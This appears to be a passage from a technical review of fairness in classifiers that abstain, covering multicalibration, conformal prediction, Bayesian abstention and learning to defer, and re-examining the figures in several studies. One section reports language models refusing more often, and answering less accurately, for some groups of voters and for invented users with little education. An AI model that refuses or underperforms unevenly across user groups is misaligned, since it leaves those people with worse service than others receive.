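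*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of explanation, and its results show how hard it is to measure the benefit. In the study, 48 people without legal expertise made simulated parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The average gap between their accuracy for Black and white candidates was 27 points when they worked alone, 17 with the recommendation and 11 with the chart, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

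However, each participant made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and gaps based on fewer decisions are larger by chance. Someone with no racial bias who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Chance alone could account for most of the narrowing that Daish and colleagues found, although they had concluded from a simulation before the study that the different numbers of decisions wouldn't distort the results.

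## Guarantees for many overlapping groups

Most methods described so far equalise results across a short list of groups, such as men and women. But everyone belongs to several groups at once, and parity for each attribute separately can hide large gaps between their combinations. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. Suppose race and sex each divide a population in half, independently of each other, and a classifier approves exactly the Black men and the white women. It satisfies demographic parity for both attributes because it approves half of each sex and half of each race, but it approves no Black women.

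Coverage by race or sex alone can hide gaps in the same way. If a model decides 90% of cases for Black men and white women but 50% for Black women and white men, and the four groups have equal numbers of cases, its coverage is 70% for each race and each sex.

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examines a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. Across 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, the share of deaths that the model correctly predicted ranged from 33% to 100%. The extremes partly reflect combinations with very few patients, but results also varied substantially among combinations with at least 100 patients and five deaths.

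### Too many combinations, too few people

Giving every combination of attributes its own threshold can leave too few people in each group to estimate its error reliably. Six attributes with three values each have 729 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people has an average of about 14 people in each. If the model decides half of their cases, a selective error of 10% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects treating each combination as a separate group for this reason, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that estimates for minority subgroups can be extremely noisy even in large datasets.

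The shortage is worst for minorities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* sorts the 45,222 people in the Adult census data by ten coarse features, such as age in three bands and education in two levels. Among non-white people, 37% have a combination of features shared by 25 people or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

Nor can a designer ask for fairness to every conceivable group. Any imperfect classifier treats one group terribly, namely the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore have the designer choose a family of groups, such as all combinations of certain attributes, and they weight each group's gap by its size:

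P( g ) × | positive rate in g − overall positive rate | ≤ γ

With this weighting, the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. But the limit is loose for small groups. With γ = 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of people can have a positive rate 50 percentage points from the average.

Enforcing the limit also requires finding the groups that break it. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find them, even for simple families of groups. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms can find such groups well enough to be useful. The team used these algorithms to train classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across a large family of groups defined by 18 protected attributes.

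### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Researchers have set similar goals for scores. A score is multiaccurate if, in every group in the chosen family, the average score is close to the share of people who are truly positive:

P( g ) × | share positive in g − average score in g | ≤ ε, for every group g

Multiaccuracy is a weak requirement. In an example from *Panprediction* (2025), half of all people are positive, and a model gives every positive person a score of 0 and every negative person a score of 1. The average score equals the share of people who are positive, so the model is multiaccurate for the population as a whole, even though it is wrong about everyone. Also requiring the scores to be calibrated overall rules out such a model.

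Multicalibration is stronger still, because it requires calibration within every group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error in a group by adding up the deviations at each score v:

sum over v of P( g, score = v ) × | share positive in g at score v − v |

The difference matters for abstention. Suppose equal numbers of women and men receive each of two scores:

| Score | Women who are positive | Men who are positive | Everyone |
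|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0% | 20% |

The score is calibrated overall. It is also multiaccurate for women and men, since each group has an average score of 0.5 and half of its members are positive. But it isn't multicalibrated, and if the model answers for everyone, it is wrong about 40% of the women and none of the men.

A designer can reach either goal by repeated correction. An algorithm finds the group where the score is furthest off, shifts the scores there, and repeats until every group is within the limit. According to *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025), adding overall calibration to multiaccuracy takes little extra work, while multicalibration takes many more rounds of searching because it has to be right even at scores that few people receive. Multicalibration also needs more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*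 proves that the number of examples grows roughly as 1/ε³ when the family of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for overall calibration. At ε = 0.01, multicalibration needs about 100 times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Matching the best errorless rule in each group

At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, applied these ideas to abstention. They wanted one classifier that makes few mistakes overall and doesn't achieve this by abstaining too much on any group in the family. They call it a multigroup selective classifier. For yes-or-no answers, it must meet two conditions:

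- P( the model decides and is wrong ) ≤ ε
- P( g, and the model abstains ) ≤ P( g, and the best reference classifier for g abstains ) + ε, for every group g

Each reference classifier combines two rules from a class of simple rules that the designer chooses, such as decision trees with three levels. One rule never gives a false positive, and the other never gives a false negative. For X-rays, the first might predict fluid only when it is unmistakable, and the second might predict no fluid only when the lungs are perfectly clear. The reference classifier gives the rules' shared prediction when they agree and abstains when they disagree, so it is never wrong.

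A different reference classifier may be best for each group, but the single model has to keep up with all of them. The construction is simple once a suitable score exists:

1. Train a score that is calibrated overall and multiaccurate for every rule in the class, restricted to every group, with a tolerance of ε²/8.
2. Answer yes if the score is at least 1 − ε.
3. Answer no if the score is at most ε.
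4. Abstain if the score lies between ε and 1 − ε.

An example with ε = 0.1 and a population of 10,000 shows why this limits abstention. In any given group, the people whom the first rule classifies as positive are all truly positive, so their scores should average 1. Under multiaccuracy, those scores can fall short by a total of at most 12.5 (the population times 0.1²/8). Anyone scoring below 0.9 falls short by more than 0.1, so at most 125 people can score that low, and the model classifies the rest as positive. The same argument applies to the people whom the second rule classifies as negative. The model therefore abstains on at most 250 people in the group whom the reference classifier would have classified, well within the 1,000 that the second condition allows.

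Overall calibration limits how often the model's answers are wrong. The model answers yes only when the score is at least 0.9, so at least about 90% of its yes answers are right, and the same holds for its no answers.

The same two cutoffs apply to everyone, instead of a separate threshold for each group. But training corrects the score group by group, so the score can depend on group membership, and the designer may still need to know each person's groups when the model makes a decision.

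When the list of groups is short, Casacuberta and Kanade offer another route. The designer trains a nearly errorless abstaining classifier for each group and lets the classifiers for all of a person's groups vote. (If abstentions count as votes, this can leave someone undecided whom one group's classifier would have decided, which the published proof overlooks. Abstaining only when all of them abstain avoids the problem and keeps the total error within ε.)

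### How much the guarantee allows

The first condition counts mistakes across the whole population. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 people, it allows the model to make 100 mistakes, all of which could fall on a group of 200. Casacuberta and Kanade bound the error within a group by ε / P(g). For a group that makes up 2% of people, this bound is 50%, the same error rate as a coin toss.

A classifier can be this bad and still meet both conditions. Suppose the only rules in the class are "always yes" and "always no". In a population of 10,000, the model gives half of the people a score of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, and it is wrong about 1% of each half, so it is perfectly calibrated. All 100 mistakes fall on a group of 200 people, 100 with each score. That group's average score is 0.5 and half of its members are positive, so the score is also multiaccurate. The model never abstains, so it meets the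 second condition.

A richer class would prevent this. If it included a rule that picks out the high scorers, the scores would not satisfy multiaccuracy, because the group's 100 high scorers have an average score of 0.99 but only half of them are positive. So how well the method protects a small group depends heavily on which rules the designer includes.

The second condition is just as loose for small groups. If the best reference classifier abstains on 10% of a group that makes up 2% of people, the model can abstain on 60% of that group and still meet the condition.

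A smaller ε tightens both limits but is hard to achieve. Keeping the same group's error to 5% requires ε = 0.001, and the model would then answer only when its score is at least 0.999 or at most 0.001. Even at ε = 0.01, the score's tolerance is 0.0000125, and estimating a single average that precisely can take more than a billion labelled cases.

Another problem is that the reference classifiers must never be wrong. Suppose everyone's chance of repaying a loan is between 10% and 90%. Any rule that approves some applicants will then have false positives, so the first rule has to reject everyone. For the same reason, the second has to approve everyone. The two disagree about every applicant, so the reference classifier abstains on everyone, and the model may do so too. The guarantee is therefore of no use when outcomes are noisy, as they usually are for income and reoffending. Mislabelled cases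 cause similar trouble, because even one false positive excludes a rule from the comparison.

When a group's outcomes are harder to predict, its reference classifiers abstain more, so the model may also abstain more on that group. The target is neither equal error nor equal coverage across groups.

Casacuberta and Kanade's work is mainly theoretical, and their experiments use only synthetic data. Each run had 10,000 cases and ten overlapping groups of roughly 400 people. In three runs with ε = 0.2, the model made predictions for 91% to 98% of each group, and 6% to 16% of those predictions were wrong. Raising ε to 0.4 increased coverage to between 95% and 100%, and no group's error rose by more than 2.4 percentage points. The model abstained so rarely that the experiments reveal little about fair abstention. They also don't test the second condition, because they leave out how often the best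 reference classifier would have abstained. At ε = 0.2, the bound on error is already 100% for a group that contains a fifth of the population.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction methods return a set of labels for each case instead of a single label. For a yes-or-no question, the set is usually {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}, and returning both labels amounts to abstaining. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of cases in which the set contains the true label, not the share the model decides. Suppose a model decides 70 of 100 X-rays and gets three of them wrong. Its coverage as a selective classifier is 70%, but its conformal coverage is 97%, because the 30 sets with both labels always contain the true one.

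The standard method takes labelled cases held back from training and records the probability that the model gave to each case's true label. To get 90% coverage, it finds a cutoff that about 90% of those probabilities exceed. If the cutoff is 0.3, a new case with an 80% chance of an effusion gets the set {yes}, and a case with a 60% chance gets both labels. The guarantee holds on average over new cases that resemble the held-back ones.

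Groups can have equal conformal coverage but very unequal selective error. Suppose a model decides all 100 cases in group A but only 20 of 100 in group B, and gets ten wrong in each group. Conformal coverage is 90% in both groups, while selective error is 10% in group A and 50% in group B.

A multigroup selective classifier also works as a conformal method. Its conformal coverage in each group is at least 1 − ε / P(g), the same bound as before, which again gives 50% for the group with 2% of people. It also limits how often it returns both labels, whereas ordinary conformal methods could meet their guarantee by returning both labels for everyone. In the synthetic experiments, Casacuberta and Kanade found their single model competitive with conformal predictors trained separately for each group. When groups overlap, separate predictors may give a person in two groups two different sets.

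### Abstaining only when the evidence rules out both answers

In June 2026, Owen O'Neill and Fintan Costello proposed a classifier with a different reason to abstain, in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that confidence thresholds penalise small groups. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely before seeing the data, the estimated chance of a positive label is:

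( positives + 1 ) / ( people + 2 )

The estimate is 20% for a group of three people with no positives and 1% for a group of 100 with none. A model with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would therefore abstain on the smaller group and answer for the larger one. Since minorities are more often in small groups, they would get more of the abstentions.

O'Neill and Costello's Fair Bayesian classifier sorts people into cells, where everyone in a cell has the same value for every recorded feature. It must give everyone in a cell the same answer. To check an answer, it considers a second sample of the same size from the same population. If N people in the cell include T positives, the rate p in that population has this distribution:

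p ~ Beta( T + 1, N − T + 1 )

Averaging over p gives the probability of each possible number of positives in the second sample. The classifier rules out answering "no" for the whole cell if a second sample with almost no positives is too unlikely, and rules out "yes" if one with almost no negatives is too unlikely.

| "No" for everyone | "Yes" for everyone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Ruled out | Answer no |
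| Ruled out | Plausible | Answer yes |
| Plausible | Plausible | Use evidence from broader groups |
| Ruled out | Ruled out | Abstain |

If three of the six people in a cell are positive, a second sample would contain no positives about 5% of the time, so both answers remain plausible. If 51 of 100 are positive, the chance is around 4 in 10²⁰, and the classifier abstains. Someone in the six-person cell gets an answer based on broader groups, such as all women in office jobs. The number of people predicted positive in each broader group must also be plausible, and an integer programme finds answers that satisfy all these limits together. The Adult data had 1,376 cells and 81,380 broader groups.

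The argument about confidence thresholds holds for models that become less confident when they have less data, but it may fail for neural networks, which can be overconfident about rare groups. The experiments don't settle this, because none of the models that O'Neill and Costello used for comparison could abstain.

If half of the people in a cell are positive, the rule makes the classifier answer when the cell is small and abstain when it is large, because only a large cell provides enough evidence that the rate is near one half. At the significance level used for Adult, the switch happens at about 40 people. People in small cells avoid extra abstentions, but the answers they get may be little better than guesses.

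The classifier can abstain even when one answer is clearly better. In a cell of 100 people with 25 positives, "no" would be right for 75% of them. But the classifier rules out "no" at the same significance level, because the probability of a second sample having no positives would be about 3 in a billion. Chow's rule would answer "no" here unless the penalty for abstaining were less than a quarter of the penalty for a mistake.

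### Tests of the Bayesian classifier

O'Neill and Costello tested their classifier on Adult, on the COMPAS data about reoffending, and on Bank Marketing, where the task is to predict which customers will accept an offer. They measured every model's accuracy on the cases that the Bayesian classifier decided.

| Dataset | Bayesian abstention | Bayesian accuracy | Decision tree accuracy | Neural network accuracy |
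|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50.4% | 94.2% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| COMPAS | 9.6% | 77.6% | 67.4% | 68.7% |
| Bank Marketing | 11.3% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 91.5% |

The ten-point lead on COMPAS is weak evidence of better predictions. O'Neill and Costello tested the Bayesian classifier on the same people it was trained on, and left a test on held-out data to future work. COMPAS had 5,388 people in 1,485 cells, an average of fewer than four per cell. When a cell contains one person, the classifier favours that person's recorded label, so it is partly reproducing labels from its training data. The other models were also trained on 80% of the cases, but their training discourages memorisation of individual people.

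The classifier's other main result, that its predictions never contradict the evidence for any group, is true by design. On the COMPAS data, the decision tree's predictions were implausible for 14% of the broader groups tested. But the standard for plausibility is loose. For example, one group in the Adult data consisted of 103 married non-white women in office jobs, 34 of whom had high incomes, and any number of predicted high earners from 2 to 67 counted as plausible. The decision tree and the neural network both predicted none, and the Bayesian classifier predicted ten.

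The classifier did not equalise errors either. On COMPAS, its accuracy across combinations of race and sex ranged from 75.9% for non-white men to 84.6% for white women, a gap of almost nine points. The decision tree's gap was only 2.4 points, but it was much less accurate.

O'Neill and Costello don't report who received the abstentions. On the Adult dataset, the classifier probably abstained more often for white people, because it abstains only in fairly large cells. Three quarters of white people were in cells of at least 100 people, compared with a quarter of non-white people.

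The abstention rate also depends on how the designer divides up the features, which must all be categorical. On the Adult dataset, the classifier abstained on half the population, and that half fell into just 63 cells. Finer age bands would split these cells, and the classifier would then answer for some of the people in them even if age had nothing to do with income.

A new person may have a combination of features that never appeared in the data. The classifier then tries adding the person to the data with each possible label, solving the whole problem again each time, and abstains if this doesn't lead to a single answer. Minorities are more likely to have rare combinations, so they could still face more abstentions in actual use.

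## Tests of whether ordinary uncertainty-based abstention makes decisions fairer

The simplest way to let a model abstain is to use a single confidence threshold with no fairness constraint. Several studies have measured how this affects each group. It reliably lowers overall error but does little to close gaps between groups in positive predictions. Its effect on error gaps depends on how researchers measure them and on what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

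### Comments that mention an identity

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments in the CivilComments data. Comments are grouped by the identities they mention, regardless of who wrote them. As in Jones and colleagues' tests, the model can rely on these mentions as misleading cues. For example, it gave a toxicity score of 0.91 to the harmless sentence "His skin is white like the Clintons."

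Surana measured calibration error by sorting comments into 15 bins by score, then averaging the gap between each bin's average score and its share of toxic comments, weighted by bin size. With standard training, the error was 0.013 overall. It was higher for comments mentioning any one of eight identities than for comments mentioning none, by amounts ranging from 0.029 for women to 0.134 for Jewish people.

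The true gaps are probably smaller, because this measure counts random variation as miscalibration. Only 83 test comments mentioned Jewish people. If half of them fell in the lowest bin and the rest were spread evenly over the other 14, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average error of about 0.11. Resampling adds more random variation, which would explain why all eight estimates lie in the lower half of their 95% intervals.

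The differences in error rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how many percentage points higher the error was for four identities than for comments that mentioned none, as Surana lowered coverage:

| Coverage | Overall error | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 | +5.1 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
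| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Abstention narrowed all four gaps and nearly closed two of them. Comments mentioning white people benefited least. Their error fell by about half, from roughly 24% to 12%, while overall error fell to a seventh of its original level. Under the group-agnostic reference of Jones and colleagues, which removes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions without looking at groups, their error would have fallen to about 4%. (Surana also writes that error on these comments stayed at 14% or more at every coverage level, which doesn't quite fit the table.)

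According to Surana, the model was confidently wrong about these comments, so the threshold didn't remove its mistakes. That is probably right, but the mistakes may not be the ones the example suggests. Only 0.5% of the harmless comments mentioning white people scored above 0.9, which works out to one comment. If the threshold at 70% coverage was higher than that comment's score, every remaining mistake was a toxic comment the model had confidently classified as harmless.

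*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns, much as O'Neill and Costello do, that models may abstain more on under-represented groups. Surana doesn't report coverage by group, but the results for comments mentioning Muslims suggest that this happened there too. The error rate on these comments more than doubled, from about 2% at 80% coverage to over 4% at 70%. Lowering coverage only removes comments and can't add mistakes, so the model must have stopped classifying at least half of the comments mentioning Muslims that it had classified at 80%.

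### Three attempts to repair the scores

Surana tried three common remedies, starting with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. The best value was 1.0, which leaves the scores unchanged. One constant can't correct a model that is well calibrated on most comments and overconfident on a few groups.

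Even when temperature scaling improves calibration, it can't make abstention fairer at a given coverage. *Safety-Flag* (2026) applied it to general-purpose language models used as content moderators and reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But a single temperature keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so a model that decides only the most confident half abstains on the same cases before and after scaling.

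The second remedy was to set a separate toxicity cutoff for each identity, so that the model calls a comment toxic if its score is above the cutoff. Surana chose the cutoffs on validation data to shrink the error gaps. On test data, the gap for comments mentioning white people fell from 19.9 points to 19.7, while the gap for comments mentioning Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. A cutoff can't separate harmless comments from toxic ones when their scores are similar.

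The third was to change the training by reweighting, which gives examples from rare groups more influence. This made the model better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones that mention an identity. But it widened the calibration gaps, to 0.232 for comments mentioning white people, a gap too large to be mostly noise. Abstention still lowered overall error, though less steeply than after standard training.

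Group DRO, which trains on the worst group's loss, removed the differences in calibration by making the model poorly calibrated for everyone, with an overall calibration error of 0.134. The error rate then rose as the model abstained more, the opposite of what Jones and colleagues found. Abstention lowers the error rate only if mistakes tend to have lower confidence than correct answers, and in Surana's model they evidently didn't. Surana blames the poor calibration, but *Safety-Flag* shows that calibration can change a great deal without affecting abstention.

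The experimental setup may be responsible. Comments that mention no identity still held 83% of the group weight, even though group DRO is supposed to shift weight towards the groups with the highest loss. Surana suggests that sampling more comments from rare groups would probably make the weights more stable. All the experiments also used the same small model, so they aren't enough to conclude that group DRO and abstention don't work together.

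### Lower error without balanced outcomes

*FairlyUncertain* reached a more general conclusion two years earlier, using tables of personal data instead of text. Its developers, Rosenblatt and Witter, trained XGBoost models and let them abstain on up to a quarter of cases. They tried several measures of uncertainty. The simplest uses the model's estimated probability p of a positive label:

uncertainty = √( p(1 − p) )

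For a yes-or-no question, this ranks cases in the same order as ordinary confidence. The table compares this rule with never abstaining. The gap in equalised odds is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Dataset | Error, deciding all | Error, abstaining | Gap in positive rates, deciding all | Gap in positive rates, abstaining | Gap in equalised odds, deciding all | Gap in equalised odds, abstaining |
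|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 22.0% | 17.6% | 18.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 | 15.3 |
| ACS Public Coverage | 26.5% | 23.6% | 25.0 | 25.7 | 21.1 | 20.7 |
| Adult | 13.9% | 10.6% | 16.8 | 15.3 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Bank Marketing | 9.2% | 6.7% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| COMPAS | 31.6% | 29.2% | 19.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| German credit | 25.1% | 23.2% | 12.9 | 10.7 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

Error fell on every dataset. The gap in positive rates narrowed on three datasets and widened on three, and most changes in either gap were smaller than the variation between runs. Abstaining at random changed the gaps about as much as abstaining by uncertainty. These results came even though the benchmark chose each method's abstention rate to minimise the sum of its error and the two gaps, which should have favoured abstention.

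Rosenblatt and Witter also compared abstention with methods built to reduce disparities. On ACS Income, methods that never abstained did best on five of the six fairness measures. One of them, which chooses cutoffs to equalise positive rates between groups, reduced the gap in those rates from 18.1 points to 2.9 while raising the error rate by only 1.3 points.

The comparison somewhat favours the fairness methods, because they directly target positive rates or equalised odds and ordinary abstention targets neither. Abstention did best on the sixth measure, equal precision, which none of the methods targeted. It narrowed the precision gap between groups from 5.7 points to between 3.2 and 3.9, while the method that nearly equalised positive rates widened it to 24.1. The benchmark therefore shows that abstention is a poor substitute for a fairness method, but it doesn't show that abstention makes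 decisions less fair.

### Abstaining when retrained models disagree

A model can be confident in an answer that would change if it were trained on data from different people. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on different random samples of the COMPAS data about reoffending. All 100 agreed about one defendant and were evenly split about another. A court using one of those models would in effect be deciding the second case by chance.

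They proposed abstaining in such cases. The method works like this:

1. Draw a random sample of the training data with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train a model on it.
3. Repeat until there are 101 models.
4. For each new case, calculate how often two randomly chosen models agree.
5. If they agree at least 75% of the time, give the majority's answer. Otherwise abstain.

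If B₀ of the B models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", then:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / ( B(B − 1) )

With 101 models, a self-consistency of 75% requires at least 87 of them to give the same answer. On COMPAS, with random forests, the method abstained on about 54% of both white and non-white defendants. Error among the rest fell from around 36% to 24% in both groups. A second version used 101 ensembles instead of 101 single models. The ensembles disagreed less often, so this version abstained on 11% of defendants, but error fell only to between 30% and 32%.

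Cooper and colleagues claimed more broadly that most standard fairness datasets are "close-to-fair" before anyone applies a fairness method. Individual models can have very different error rates for the same group, so a researcher who trains only a few may find a large disparity that mostly reflects chance. When they averaged over many models, the gaps between groups were usually only a few percentage points. Adult was one of two exceptions. They found similarly small gaps in two large sets of American mortgage applications, one with more than 500,000 records.

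This seems to contradict *FairlyUncertain*, which tested the same self-consistency measure, found no reliable improvement in fairness and remarked on the conflict.

### Why the two studies disagree

One reason is that they emphasise different measures. Cooper and colleagues' main results concern error rates, while *FairlyUncertain* also stresses positive rates. The two studies agree on positive rates. In Cooper and colleagues' appendix, the gap in positive predictions between non-white and white defendants in COMPAS grew from 13.0 to 24.3 percentage points when random forests could abstain.

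The other reason is how they calculated the error rates. A false negative rate normally means the share of truly positive people whom the model calls negative, and Cooper and colleagues define it that way. But in their tables, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate. Among women in Adult, for example, they are 3.7% and 5.3%, and the total error is 9.0%. The figures must therefore be shares of everyone the model decided. The same tables contain enough information to calculate the usual rate:

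false negative rate = false negatives / ( predicted positives − false positives + false negatives )

For women in Adult, this is 5.3 / (9.8 − 3.7 + 5.3), or 46%. The table compares the published figures for random forests with the usual rates:

| Group | Published figure, deciding all | Published figure, abstaining | Usual rate, deciding all | Usual rate, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 46% | 46% |
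| Adult, men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 37% | 29% |
| COMPAS, non-white | 19.0% | 13.4% | 39% | 27% |
| COMPAS, white | 19.9% | 17.1% | 51% | 54% |

The definition of the rate changes the conclusion. In the published figures for Adult, men have the higher rate and abstention narrows the gap from 6.3 points to 4.1. With the usual definition, women have the higher rate, because far fewer of them are recorded as high earners and the model misses nearly half of those who are. Abstention lowers men's rate and leaves women's unchanged, so the gap grows from 10 points to 17. On COMPAS, the usual definition raises the gap before abstention from less than one point to 12, and abstention widens it to 27.

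The two studies then largely agree. Without abstention, *FairlyUncertain* found a gap of 9.2 points between men and women on Adult, close to the recalculated 10. The gap also grew when its models abstained, but by less, at one to three points for most ways of measuring uncertainty. This may be partly because its models abstained on fewer people.

These figures cover only decided cases, so the model may not have made any new errors on women in Adult, as with the missed effusions in the X-ray example. The recalculation still undermines the claim that these two datasets are close to fair, at least by the standard of equalised odds. Equal overall error on COMPAS is a weaker result, because groups with the same error rate can still be subject to different kinds of mistakes.

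The warning about relying on a few models still holds. But Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models is a limited test of a prediction, because all of them can be consistently wrong. If every training sample contains the same misleading shortcut, all 101 models will probably learn it. The disagreement score can also be arbitrary. When Rosenblatt and Witter changed only the maximum depth of the decision trees, the score of the most affected person varied with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.26, on a scale from 0 to about 0.5. The standard deviation was 0.07 to 0.13 for the simple formula based on p, which has the same range. Whether a model abstains on someone may therefore depend on a technical setting unrelated to that person.

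### A language model that declines to classify people

Language models abstain when they refuse a request or answer "unknown". In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured both abstention and accuracy by group. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the names of North Carolina voters who had reported their race when registering, and asked for each person's race or ethnicity. Researchers often infer this from names when they lack better data.

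| Voters | Left without a label | Accuracy among those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| White | 67.5% | about 94% |
| Asian | 29.4% | 88.9% |
| Hispanic | 18.2% | 94.4% |

(The figure for white voters follows from the others and the overall accuracy.) Black voters had the lowest coverage and the lowest accuracy. The model correctly labelled only 17% of all Black voters in the sample, although its overall accuracy among labelled voters was 89.3%. Part of that accuracy came from labelling easier names. A specialised classifier was right 94.1% of the time when it labelled only the half of the voters it was most confident about.

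The model abstained partly for reasons other than uncertainty. It left 50% of voters unlabelled, refusing outright for 21% of all voters and mostly answering "unknown" for the other 29%. When Pipal and colleagues added each voter's county, which makes race easier to infer, the share it labelled fell to 31%. They suggest that adding the county made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person. A threshold on the model's confidence couldn't correct this behaviour.

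Unequal abstention can also distort research that uses the labels. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Missing labels accounted for 4.4 of those years, mainly because the model tended to answer "unknown" for older Black voters.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether responses depend on who is asking, by putting short descriptions of invented users before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus, a model now long out of date, refused almost 11% of questions when the description said the user had little education and wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. Its accuracy was also lower for such users, but the accuracy figures count refusals as failures, so they don't give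 the error rate among the questions it answered.

### Small numbers at low coverage

As a model abstains more, each group has fewer decided cases and fewer mistakes, which makes its error rate harder to estimate. If a model decides n cases in a group and gets a share p of them wrong, a common formula for the 95% interval, with z = 1.96, is:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

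With 100 decisions and five mistakes, the interval runs from about 2% to 11%. With 500 decisions and 25 mistakes, the error rate is still 5%, but the interval is about 3.4% to 7.3%.

Comparisons between groups are even less certain. Suppose the model makes five mistakes in 100 decisions for one group and ten in 100 for another. The second group's observed error rate is twice as high, but a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +13 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a very large one.

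When errors are rare, the precision of a group's estimated error rate depends more on the number of mistakes than on the number of decisions. The standard error, as a share of the error rate, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of mistakes, or 45% for five mistakes and 20% for 25. If abstention has reduced a group's error rate to 1%, a researcher needs about 10,000 decided cases in that group to estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value.

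Few of the studies come close to this. In Surana's table, the result for comments mentioning Muslims at 80% coverage is based on at most five mistakes, because there were only 247 such comments to begin with. The later rise from 0.8 to 3.7 points is therefore weak evidence about the model, and Surana gives no intervals for these figures.

German credit is an even clearer case. Cooper and colleagues' version has 690 people, and they held back 20% to 30% of them for testing. With decision trees, their method abstained on 65% of the test cases, which left roughly 50 to 70 people, men and women combined. The error was 9.8% for women, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points across ten random splits of the data, and 9.5% for men. Cooper and colleagues describe the results on this dataset as statistically equivalent for the two sexes, but a sample this small couldn't reliably detect a difference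 of ten points. The groups also look alike partly because the model predicted good credit for almost everyone it decided (99.6% of the women and 97.7% of the men).

A researcher can use the expected coverage in each group to decide how many labelled cases to collect. If the model abstains on half the cases in a group, the test set needs 1,000 labelled cases from that group to yield 500 decisions. If the model abstains on three quarters of them, as Haiku did with Black voters, the test set needs 2,000.

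## What happens to the people the model does not judge

Selective error leaves out everyone on whom the model abstains. Somebody usually decides those cases too, and that person also makes mistakes. A group's total error combines both kinds:

total error of g = coverage of g × selective error of g + (1 − coverage of g) × reviewers' error on the rest of g

Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of the cases it decides in each of two groups. It decides 90% of group A and 60% of group B, and reviewers are wrong about 20% of the rest. For every 1,000 people in each group:

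| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's decisions | 900 | 600 |
| Model's mistakes | 45 | 30 |
| Reviewers' decisions | 100 | 400 |
| Reviewers' mistakes | 20 | 80 |
| Total error | 6.5% | 11% |

The two groups have equal selective error, but group B's total error is 4.5 points higher. This gap is the difference in coverage (30 points) multiplied by the difference between the reviewers' error and the model's (15 points). If reviewers were wrong only 2% of the time, group B's lower coverage would help it, and its total error would be 3.8%, compared with 4.7% for group A.

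Abstention may have helped group B despite the gap, because reviewers get the cases the model found hardest. If the model would have been wrong about 30% of those cases, letting it decide every case would have given total error rates of 7.5% and 15%, so abstention reduced errors in both groups and narrowed the gap. If it would have been wrong about only 15% of them, the totals would have been 6% and 9%, so abstention increased errors in both groups. To tell whether abstention helped, a designer needs to know how often reviewers are wrong in each group. That can be hard to measure, since a lender never finds out whether the applicants its staff refused would have repaid.

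### Learning when to defer

Under Chow's rule, every abstention costs the same, as if the person who takes over were equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the model to take account of who decides next, which they call learning to defer. Let s be 1 if the model defers on a case and 0 if it decides. The two approaches minimise different sums over the training cases:

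abstention at a fixed cost: (1 − s) × model's loss + s × γ

learning to defer: (1 − s) × model's loss + s × decision-maker's loss

The loss grows as the probability given to the true label falls, and γ is the fixed penalty for abstaining. If the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, the second sum reduces to the first, so ordinary abstention is a special case of deferral.

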